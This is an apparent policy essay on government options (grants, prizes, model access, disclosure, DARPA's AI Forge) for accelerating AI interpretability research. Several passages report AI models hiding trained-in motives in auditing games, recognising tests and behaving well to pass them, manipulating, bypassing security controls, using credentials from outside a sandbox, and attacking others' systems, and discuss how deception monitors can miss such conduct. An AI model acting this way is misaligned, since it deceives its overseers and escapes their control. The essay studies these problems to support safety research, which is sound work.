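# Government rules that could accelerate AI interpretability research: options, precedents and trade-offs

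## What interpretability research is and why governments might support it

Interpretability is AI research that explains a model's behaviour by what happens inside it, in terms people can understand and test. Most of the work now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. The companies that build these models can record every input and output, but generally cannot explain why a given input led to a given output. Researchers, companies and advisers to the US government have therefore proposed policies to speed up the research.

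### Why a trained model is opaque

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so when a program misbehaves, someone can look for the line responsible. Language models aren't written this way. Developers choose the structure of the calculation, the training text and a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. These numbers, called weights, make up the model, so anyone who copies them has the model. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares the process to growing a plant. The grower chooses the species, water, light and trellis, but not the plant's exact shape.

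When somebody uses the model, it produces a second set of numbers. It converts the user's words into long lists of numbers, transforms these step by step, and converts the result back into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls the numbers in the middle by their usual name, activations. Unlike the weights, activations change with every input. A developer can print out both in full, but nobody can understand what the numbers mean by reading them.

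A neuron is a small unit of calculation in these networks. Early research on image models found neurons that each responded to one thing, such as cars or wheels, but most neurons in language models respond to many unrelated words and ideas. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using combinations of them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a simplified example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, but *n* neurons form *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so 10,000 neurons already form about 50 million, and real models combine many neurons at varying strengths.

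Researchers disagree about how much of AI models' opacity comes from the models themselves and how much from the tools used to study them. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, who blames the tools. One often-cited neuron in an image model responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, which seem unrelated but are both pointed. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using current AI tools on a random sample of 500 neurons, he now estimates that about 70% have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that this gives a complete picture, because a neuron with an innocent meaning on its own may do something else in combination with others.

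Asking a model to explain its reasoning does not reliably reveal how it reached an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the standard method of carrying the 1. It probably learned to explain addition from text that people wrote, but learned to do addition in some other way.

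### What a finding looks like

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model completed it with "Austin". The answer alone does not show whether the model had memorised it from its training text or had worked out first that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

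The researchers built a substitute for part of the model that used 30 million "features" in place of neurons. Features are patterns that often match a recognisable concept. The researchers then traced how the features affected one another on this one prompt. Features for Dallas helped activate features for Texas, and these, together with features for "capital", helped activate features that made the answer "Austin" more likely. The model also used some shortcut reasoning at the same time.

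The two-step account was still only a hypothesis because the map described the substitute model, so the team tested the account by intervening in the real one. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too and the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that was not a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a parallel prompt about Oakland, leaving the Dallas prompt unchanged, the model output "Sacramento".

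An interpretability finding differs from a plausible story because it names a step inside the model and an experiment could have shown the claim to be wrong. The work is slow, and the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

Four families of method recur in the policy debate:

- A probe looks for one chosen concept: researchers average a model's activations over many texts about, say, cats, and use the result as a marker for that concept elsewhere.
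- A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that breaks activations down into features nobody specified beforehand.
- Circuit tracing links features into a chain of steps, as in the Dallas case.
- Methods that translate activations into text produce ordinary sentences; in Anthropic's version one copy of the model describes an activation, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards descriptions that allow a close match.

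### Three levels of access

All four methods need access to a model's internals, which a chatbot's paying customers never see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) borrows three terms from software testing to describe the access an outsider may have.

| Level | What the researcher gets | Interpretability work it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and reads outputs | None on the internals |
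| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words, or some activations | Depends on what the developer supplies; very little from probabilities alone |
| White-box | Weights, activations and the freedom to train the model further | All of it |

Casper and colleagues add two categories of access that matter for policy. "De facto white-box" access lets researchers run any analysis on a model but not copy its weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

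Terms such as "grey-box access" need to be defined in a statute because papers use them differently. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), grey-box access includes a limited view of a model's internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies the same term to a business that has the logs and prompts of a model it rents, but no access to its internals. A rule that promised researchers "grey-box access" could therefore be met without showing them any internals, which would make it useless for interpretability. Outsiders usually get less access than either definition describes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access as often black-box only and dependent on the developer's discretion.

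### Who does the work

Company teams, including those at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have the fullest access to models. University groups mostly study models whose weights anyone may download. David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University leads the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that lets outside researchers run experiments inside a model without copying it. The nonprofit Transluce builds tools for examining models and audits models under contract to companies and governments.

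Start-ups are the newest group, and Goodfire is the best funded of those named here. Anthropic was among its early investors, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. By February 2026, Goodfire had raised a further $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026).

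### The economic case, and the reply to it

Once someone publishes a method for looking inside models, every developer, regulator and customer can use it without reducing anyone else's benefit. Economists call such methods public goods and expect markets to supply too little of them. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), by researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, Tsinghua and elsewhere, applies this concept to AI safety as a whole.

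Suppose a method for detecting deceptive behaviour would cost $10 million to develop and, once published, would be worth $4 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $20 million, but none would spend $10 million alone to gain $4 million. A grant of slightly more than $6 million to one of them would get the work done. If one developer instead valued the method at $12 million, it would pay for the research anyway, and the same grant would produce no extra research. A measure's additionality is the research it causes beyond what would have happened without it, and most of the argument about public support depends on it.

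In *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?* (2023), Caleb Watney, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, made the market-failure case for interpretability funding to a US House committee. He said that companies naturally spend less time on a general understanding of how models make decisions than on commercial applications, and called for an interpretability effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project. He also argued that regulators can only set standards that the technology can meet, so funding research now gives them more rules to choose from later.

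Governments spend less on AI than private investors do. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts US federal spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025 and private US investment in AI at over $109 billion in 2024. The private figure is about 33 times as large, but it covers total investment rather than just research, and neither figure isolates interpretability.

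Because models are concentrated in a few firms, even a funded researcher may have nothing suitable to study. Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) gave the US government an example in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*. They noted that research on the internals of "reasoning" models, which write out long deductions before they answer, had centred on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 because DeepSeek had published its weights and OpenAI had not. OpenAI's models came first and were, in their view, better. They have a stake in the remedy, since the submission asks for money for NDIF, which Bau directs, but their point about access does not depend on their recommendations.

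One objection to government support is that firms already have good commercial reasons to invest. Banks must be able to explain mortgage decisions, so they cannot use a model that nobody can explain, and a developer who solved that problem could sell the solution. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, and invited competitors who disliked the prospect to invest more themselves. Goodfire's investors evidently expect a market. Bau and colleagues argue that interpretability will decide which companies dominate AI, which slightly weakens their own request, because companies should then need less persuading to pay for it. Firms also share some of their research. Anthropic, for example, released the code for its activation-to-text method, along with trained versions for several open models.

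The reply succeeds against subsidies for interpretability in general, but it is weaker against support for the parts that firms have least reason to fund. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems with measurable practical results. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, towards safety work likely to be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two of the leading company teams have thus reduced the long-term work that a public funder would normally see as its responsibility. They may have done so because the work was going badly, in which case a government should hesitate before funding it. Shared measures of progress and research by people the developer does not employ look like safer candidates for support.

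### Where the policy idea comes from

The US National Security Commission on AI recommended federal money for interpretable AI in its 2021 final report, well before the current generation of chatbots. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment*, sent to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration in June 2023, says more specifically that governments should encourage interpretability research but not yet require its results.

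Anthropic asked for grants and incentives for interpretability at universities, nonprofits and companies, which would allow useful work on smaller models outside the leading laboratories. It called rules that demand interpretable models premature because developers could not comply with them and nobody knew how to measure interpretability. Without a measure, a regulator could not have told whether a developer had complied. The company also warned governments against "explanations" that give no measurable insight into a model. It did not rule out a later requirement for models above some threshold of capability, and noted that such a rule could lead laboratories to invest more. In the same document, it supported other regulation, namely compulsory outside testing before release and the registration of large training runs.

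Amodei's April 2025 essay made the idea widely known. It centres on an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal a model's tendency to deceive, its weak points and its dangerous knowledge. The argument for such a scan begins with deception, which behavioural tests are least reliable at detecting because a deceptive model may behave well while being tested. Amodei conceded that at the time there was no compelling evidence of dangerous deception in natural conditions, and thought interpretability was the most likely way to find some. On this view, the research is useful to a government even if the fear turns out to be groundless.

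The essay makes three requests:

1. Companies, academics and nonprofits should do more of the research. Amodei considered much of it feasible without huge computing resources.
2. Governments should adopt light rules that oblige companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and the public could see which of them took more care.
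3. Democracies should restrict exports of advanced chips to China, so as to gain a lead of a year or two and spend part of it on interpretability.

Amodei opposed mandating the scans, at least at that stage, because the practice was so undeveloped that it was unclear what a law should require. In a footnote, he says he wants interpretability to work like a hidden exam, independent of training. He advises developers not to train models directly on its results, since a model might then learn to appear sound on the scan without being sound. A law that set a pass mark would therefore create a further problem, because it would give companies a motive to train on the results.

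The argument for urgency is that powerful AI could arrive before researchers can reliably inspect it. Amodei would "bet strongly" on a reliable MRI for AI within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035, but thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, three to nine years earlier. Anthropic's more modest goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

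Amodei's company sells AI models and already had a large interpretability team, so he could expect disclosure rules to make the company look good. He had also said that it would seek an advantage from interpretability. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that in late 2026 he called for mandatory risk assessments, compulsory outside testing and regulators with the power to block a model's release or training. These measures go far beyond the light disclosure he had favored earlier, but they would not require models to be interpretable.

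Others have since extended the menu. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* adds prizes, tax credits, joint research agreements and a preference for interpretable systems in federal purchasing. A government that wants to act can:

- pay for research through grants, prizes, tax credits or a promise to buy a tool once somebody has built it;
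- provide computing power and open models to study;
- arrange access to the internals of closed models;
- require companies to disclose what interpretability work they do;
- favour interpretable systems in its own purchasing, and develop standards for measuring them;
- require explanations of automated decisions;
- require companies to inspect models before release;
- slow the growth of AI capabilities, or protect a lead over rivals, so that the research has more time.

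## What interpretability can do now and what holds it back

A government measure speeds up interpretability research only if it addresses something that is slowing the research down. Grants achieve little if researchers have no suitable models to study, and even access to models is of little use if nobody can tell which methods work. The choice among the options above therefore depends on what interpretability tools can already do and what limits further progress.

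### Auditing games

An auditing game is the closest thing the field has to an exam. One team trains a hidden flaw into a model, and other teams try to find it. The first team knows what the flaw is, so it can check their findings.

Anthropic ran an early game of this kind, which Amodei described in April 2025. Several teams found the flaw, and some made good use of interpretability tools. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers from March 2025, listed sparse autoencoders, analysis of the training data and "prefills" among the most effective methods. In a prefill, an investigator writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model carry on. The last two methods don't require understanding the model's internals, so the game did not show how much interpretability had added.

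*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) measured this more directly in a later game, which tested Anthropic's method for translating activations into text. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive. It was first trained on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the models developers often use to score another model's answers during training. One such bias was a liking for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. To win, an auditor had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited known errors in reward models, so finding the habits alone was not enough.

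The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the researchers varied its tools. When the agent had no access to the training data, it won 12% to 15% of the time with the activation-to-text tool and less than 3% of the time without it, according to Anthropic. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the game. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected the habits.

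So the tool made success at least four times as likely, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. A run that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that nothing is there, which matters for any law that would require inspections. The result also depended on which layer of the model the researchers examined. A version of the tool trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. Sometimes a plain search of the training data worked better. When the auditor could search only the first-stage training documents, it often found the fictitious study almost immediately, and the tool was mostly a distraction. The auditor did worse when it could also search the later training data, because it spent most of its time there.

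Planted flaws may also be easier to read than faults that arise by themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines the latter. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When an AI agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had misled it.

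The researchers collected many such cases and asked a second agent to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Some of these predictors saw only the conversation, while others could also use one of three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders and the activation-to-text method. None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for predictors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better prompts and settings. The activation-to-text descriptions usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

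This finding is awkward for the field and hard to attribute to hostility, since three of the four researchers had also worked on the activation-to-text paper. However, the agents could read activations but not change them, so the study doesn't cover experiments like the one that turned "Austin" into "Sacramento". The behaviours were also visible in the conversation, whereas an auditor looking for a hidden motive has less evidence to work with. Still, for ordinary errors, the best evidence came from editing the prompt and rerunning the model, which requires only black-box access.

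### Use in testing before release

Companies have found interpretability tools most useful where behavioural tests are unreliable. Smith and colleagues describe Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, meaning harmful actions that its developer did not intend. The rate of such behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers identified a direction in the activations that corresponded to being tested and subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived that direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. It is hard to show that such a subtraction removed the awareness of being tested and did not simply disturb the model.

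Anthropic used the activation-to-text method to look for unspoken awareness of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6. The method found signs of it 16% of the time in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a common measure of coding ability, and below 1% in real conversations with users. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the measure by rewriting test prompts to be more realistic, which tended to lower it. They warn that the percentages are good only for comparing one test with another. On a test involving blackmail, the method detected less awareness than the model had openly expressed, apparently because it sampled only 50 points in each long response.

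The same method helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or other languages. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from irrelevant cues that the user was a foreign speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt was in English but the answer was still in another language.

Anthropic also uses interpretability to monitor training. *White-Box Interpretability*, a guide to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated system that flagged training transcripts in which chosen features were unusually active. The system revealed episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security controls. In one case, a feature that researchers had labelled as guilt was active while the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them.

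The need for such methods is growing. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed test environment. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, against 39% for Mythos 5. However, Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, so some of the improvement may come from better recognition of tests. Anthropic says it uses interpretability, monitoring, transcript reviews and outside testing to judge how the model will behave in the real world.

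Nearly all of these accounts come from one company describing its own models. Outsiders cannot repeat the work without the models' internals.

### Why the leading teams changed course

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team said it had turned to nearer-term work because a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult and safety staff needed answers quickly. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If models write down less of their reasoning, developers have more need to read it from the activations. Anthropic also had real incidents to explain, including some in which Claude had attacked other people's computer systems.

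Tools that turn activations into text now underlie monitors Anthropic runs on models in use. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Governments should treat this as the best available description of the technology, because it comes from a team with full access to its models and little reason to understate what its tools can do.

Google DeepMind's team had also changed direction a year earlier, largely because of its results with sparse autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 on them and judged its progress mainly by how closely the features could reconstruct a model's activations. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a given score meant in practice. The team learned more by testing the features on actual tasks. It had expected detectors built from them to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Attempts to make a model forget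 chosen knowledge also went poorly. Smith and colleagues still recommend sparse autoencoders for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but they decided that the method did not justify the effort the field was putting into it.

### The sceptics and the replies

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott called the search for mechanisms "misguided" in the title of a 2025 essay. Nanda, whose team does this research, titled an essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, lists both essays among the critiques of the field. Nanda's claim is narrower, since a method can be worth having without being reliable.

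A good deal of evidence supports the broader claim. Astral Codex Ten recounts how strategies that worked on small research models failed on real ones, and how different teams produced different maps of the same model. A feature that seemed to represent "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. Smith and colleagues add that when a researcher disables one part of a model, other parts compensate, so the experiment doesn't show cleanly what the disabled part did. They also see no sign that models designed to be interpretable will become cheap enough to compete at the frontier.

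Nanda's claim rests on the difficulty of proving a negative. A monitor for deception has to find the deceptive thought wherever it occurs and whatever form it takes, and researchers cannot list in advance everything they might miss. The neurons he describes, which act differently in combination, are one example. Good benchmark scores may not show that a monitor catches all deception. Smith and colleagues imagine a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a benchmark made of such thoughts but miss a model that deceived strategically.

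Defenders of the research reply that partial understanding was enough to rescue the tests of Sonnet 4.5, even though the researchers knew very little about how the model recognised a test. They also argue that interpretability should be compared with alternatives such as reading a model's written reasoning, which are getting worse, rather than with a perfect detector. Models may also be less tangled than people thought. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the units examined had one main function and that only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. He reported similar results for models with trillions of weights.

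In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged this work important but overhyped. Cammarata's earlier figure of 1.7% came from a different model, so the difference between the two percentages does not measure progress. Even if it did, a list of what each neuron responds to would not be enough to predict what the whole model will do next.

The sceptics' evidence is a strong argument against any rule that treats a clean scan as proof of safety, but a much weaker one against funding research, because Smith and colleagues themselves could not rule out that the ambitious approach would succeed with more time and money. They regard it as one bet among several, and a public funder could reasonably do the same.

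### Whether the research speeds up capabilities

Another worry is that people who understand a model better can also make it more powerful. If so, a subsidy meant for safety would shorten the time available to make AI safe.

Developers see some commercial value in the research. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire's researchers are also to work inside OpenAI as outside assessors, and their main task includes monitoring and debugging training runs. The discovery of the faulty translations improved Claude as a product and also made it better understood. If interpretability opened up regulated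 uses such as mortgage lending, the revenue could also pay for further development.

None of this measures a gain in capability. Interpretability probably hasn't produced a large one so far, since its methods often fail to beat a simple baseline even on safety tasks. That could change if Cammarata is right. A funder can lower the risk of capability gains by favoring work on auditing and monitoring over work on improving training, but cannot remove it, because the tool that found hidden test awareness in Opus 4.6 also found the bad data.

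### What holds the research back

A shortage of money is the constraint governments know best how to relieve, but the evidence that interpretability is short of money is mixed. Tens of millions of dollars had gone into the field before Goodfire's latest $150 million. But DARPA's *AI Forge* describes problems that private industry underfunds because they offer no immediate commercial return. Its examples include tracing why an AI system failed after a long series of actions, and explaining decisions to military operators whose lives may depend on them. DARPA, the US defence research agency, runs the programme with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST. DARPA has an interest in finding a gap for its own programme to fill, but its reasoning fits the retreat of the company teams from long-term work. Money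 seems fairly plentiful for research that sells but short for research with distant or public benefits, which grants and prizes would suit.

Few people are trained in interpretability. *Reverse engineering* estimates that its branch of the field has 100 to 200 full-time researchers. Amodei wants many more, and suggests that neuroscientists would find the move rewarding. Nanda told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the field is probably too popular compared with other AI safety research, although it still needs people. Companies can also move staff faster than universities can train them. Mathur reports that in late 2026 Anthropic was transferring more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, as many as the lower estimate for all of reverse engineering, though few of them may work on interpretability. Fellowships would add newcomers, unlike grants that only let universities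 bid for the same few specialists.

Interpretability methods differ greatly in how much computing power they need. An investigation by Karvonen and colleagues cost $1 to $2, so 10,000 would cost $10,000 to $20,000, and a cheaper model did successful ones for less than a tenth of the price. Reading activations as text takes much more computing. Developers must train two further copies of the model, and the tool then generates hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) for every activation it reads. If it generated 300 for each token of a 10,000-token transcript, the resulting 3 million tokens would cost $75 at $25 per million, the price Karvonen and colleagues give for Claude Opus output. A laboratory could afford this for a few suspicious transcripts but not for millions. Public computing would help most with such methods and with large open models.

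Limited access to the strongest models is a tighter constraint, because the behaviour that most needs explaining tends to appear in them first. Open-weight models, some of which now have trillions of weights, reduce the problem. Mathur puts the general gap between US and Chinese models at six to 12 months. Researchers can study something close to the frontier, but not the model a company is about to release, and a finding about one model may not hold for another with different training. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, who may see unfinished models, source code and training data as their work requires. Mowshowitz points out that this falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. The access is also voluntary, and only a rule, or a condition attached to something companies want from government, would make it dependable.

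Developers have good reason to investigate faults that customers complain about, such as a model answering in Russian. They have less reason to look hard for a hidden motive that would delay a release, or to publish what they find. Some companies do publish unwelcome results, as Anthropic did with the failed test of its own tools, but they choose what to study and when to report it. Disclosure duties would let outsiders see which companies use interpretability before release and what they do with the results, but would do little for research with no bearing on the next product.

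The lack of agreed measures may be the most damaging constraint because it makes spending on the other constraints harder to judge. The activation-to-text tool did well in an auditing game but added nothing in the study of natural behaviour. An official who saw only one of these results would reach the wrong conclusion about whether to fund it. Google DeepMind lost much of a year to a measure that did not reflect usefulness, despite having expert staff and strong incentives to notice. DARPA wants benchmarks tied to real missions. Public bodies could pay for a varied set of shared tests, but would need to replace them regularly because researchers will learn to do well on any fixed set.

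Automated researchers have begun to change which of these problems is most pressing. AI agents now play the auditor in auditing games and generate thousands of explanations of model behaviour with little human labour. This eases the shortage of people and makes checking the scarcer resource. DARPA warns that automation could produce fluent but false explanations that people trust too readily. Karvonen and colleagues addressed this by running each proposed change on the model and counting the results instead of relying on the agent's opinion. Automated labour also has limits, since Claude Fable 5 could not make the three tools informative in a night's work. A programme that pays only for salaries could quickly become outdated, so it would be safer to fund AI agents, computing and independent checks as well.

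Funding without access to stronger models pays for more work on weaker ones, and even researchers with access need good measures before anyone can rank their findings. I think the evidence supports addressing access and measurement first, which would favour rules that cost governments relatively little money.

| Constraint | How tight it appears | Rule that would address it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Tight for long-term and public-interest work, loose for commercial work | Grants, prizes and purchase commitments |
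| Trained people | Moderate, and easing as AI agents take on routine work | Fellowships and training grants |
| Computing power | Slight for prompt experiments, severe for reading activations at scale | Public computing and support for open models |
| Access to the strongest models | Severe for outsiders, though open models help | Protected or required access to internals |
| Company incentives | Strong for product faults, weak for distant or unwelcome findings | Disclosure duties and purchasing preferences |
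| Agreed measures | Severe, because leading tests give conflicting results | Public benchmarks and technical standards |
| Checking automated research | Growing as agents produce more explanations | Funding for replication and independent tests |

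## Public money: grants, prizes, purchase commitments and tax credits

Governments that fund interpretability research must decide when to pay. A grant pays for the work in advance, while a prize or a commitment to buy a finished tool pays only if somebody succeeds. A tax credit refunds part of what companies spend. The timing determines who loses money if the research fails, which is likely given that the best-documented auditing tool still loses at least 85% of its auditing games.

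The Federation of American Scientists recommends nearly all of these measures. Its memo also proposes fast, flexible grants, tax credits for businesses that adopt interpretable AI, and research agreements under which agencies, AI companies and interpretability groups would look for security flaws together and use interpretability tools to fix them. To fund this work, the White House's science council would name interpretability a strategic priority in the national AI research plan, the budget office would tell agencies to follow the plan, and Congress would appropriate the money.

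The memo argues more convincingly for interpretability than for any particular way of funding it, and it gives no evidence of how these funding tools have performed elsewhere. Most of the available evidence comes from other fields, such as vaccines, energy start-ups and software security.

### Who pays for failure

| Tool | When the government pays | Who loses if the research fails | Research it suits |
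|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Before or during the work | The government | Open questions whose answers nobody can specify in advance |
| Prize | After a team passes a published test or wins a contest | The competitors | Problems with a clear test and many plausible approaches |
| Purchase commitment | After a working product exists, for each unit bought | The developer and its investors | Turning a method that nearly works into a dependable tool |
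| Tax credit | After a company has spent the money | Mostly the company | Work that profitable companies already want to do |

Suppose an auditing tool would cost $20 million to develop and has a 30% chance of working. A grant costs the government $20 million whether or not the tool works. A developer who had to finance the attempt would need a prize of about $67 million to break even on average, since 30% of $67 million is about $20 million. The prize's expected cost to the government is also about $20 million, but the government pays nothing if the attempt fails. A $30 million prize would attract only competitors who also expected sales or prestige, even though it exceeds the development cost. Rivals would reduce each competitor's chance of winning, so the prize might have to be larger than $67 million.

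Few university laboratories could borrow $20 million on those terms, which is one reason to fund them with grants. The other is that the field has few agreed measures of results. Officials can award a grant because the research question is good, but paying for results requires them to define what counts as a result.

The best evidence on grants to young companies comes from Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017), a study of small-business research grants from the US Department of Energy. The department ranked its applicants, so Howell could compare firms just above the cut-off with similar firms just below it. A first award of about $150,000 roughly doubled a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital and also increased its patents and revenue. The effect was strongest for firms short of money, apparently because the grant paid for a prototype. Much larger second-stage awards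 had little effect. On this evidence, a government should make small, early grants to people who cannot raise money elsewhere, such as a new interpretability group with an untested idea, rather than to a company like Goodfire.

### AI Forge: what the US government is asking for

AI Forge is a US grant programme for university research on interpretability, AI control (keeping a system within its operator's intentions) and adversarial robustness (a system's resistance to deliberate attack). It grew out of the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told DARPA to lead a programme on all three subjects with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF).

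In January 2026 the organisers held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The participants agreed on 15 research challenges, five for each subject, which DARPA published on June 1. The five under interpretability ask researchers to:

1. turn methods that identify the internal causes of a decision into tools with which operators can predict, explain and audit a model's behaviour, including under stress;
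2. find out why a system failed after a long series of interactions, without looking inside the model;
3. automate explanations for different kinds of user, and for images, audio and other sensor data as well as text, while continually checking that the explanations are true;
4. trace how an AI agent sets goals, plans, uses tools and updates its memory, so that an operator can reconstruct why it took a sequence of actions;
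5. evaluate scientific work by AI systems that know more than human experts, when there may be no immediate way to tell whether a result is right.

The challenge on internal causes is the closest to the experiments that changed a model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". DARPA complains that many current methods show only that a feature is correlated with a decision, and it wants testable causal claims. It also suggests using the same tools on models trained on scientific data, to extract ideas that people have not yet discovered.

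Some of the other challenges would let a university win interpretability funding from AI Forge without examining a model's internals. The one on long failures deliberately rules out access to internals, and the one on scientific work is about judging an AI system's output. Both topics may deserve funding, since an operator often has no access to the weights of a rented system. But anyone counting AI Forge as interpretability spending would need to check which challenges the winning projects address.

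### The terms of an award

A team first submits a five-page abstract. A governing council invites some applicants to a "Pitch Day" and chooses the winners. Riverside Research, which administers the programme, then negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. Each winning team has 12 months to do the work and demonstrate the results to the council.

Official documents give two figures for the size of an AI Forge award. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, mentions projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more. DARPA issued it for planning purposes and said it was not inviting proposals. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, published by the contractor that runs the programme's website, gives the rules for the first competition, which cap awards at $1.5 million, including labour and overheads. The wider range shows what DARPA had in mind for the programme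 as a whole.

Computing does not count towards the $1.5 million cap. Teams estimate the cloud computing and model credits they need, with no fixed ceiling, so a project's total value could be well above the cap. That helps with methods such as translating activations into text, where computing can cost more than staff. But model credits don't necessarily include access to a model's internals, and the published rules do not guarantee it.

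Only US universities and military academies can lead a project. National laboratories and federally funded research centres cannot take part. Companies and consultants may join as partners if Riverside Research approves, so Goodfire or Transluce could contribute to a university's project but not propose one.

Each university may submit one abstract per cycle, on one challenge. If it sends several, the organisers read only the first that meets the rules. A university with strong groups in both interpretability and robustness has to choose between them before any outside expert sees either proposal. Northeastern, where David Bau's laboratory has spent years on interpretability, gets the same single entry as a university new to the subject. The rule probably spreads the money more widely and keeps the reviewers' workload manageable. Researchers can still co-lead another university's proposal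 without using up their own university's entry, which makes the limit less strict.

The limits on foreign nationals may matter more. Leaders and co-leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign researchers can participate, even as technical leads. Every foreign national, including permanent residents, needs a written justification, two identity documents and approval before the pitch stage. Foreign students earn more than half of US doctorates in computer science, so many interpretability groups will have to complete this paperwork for several members on an already tight schedule.

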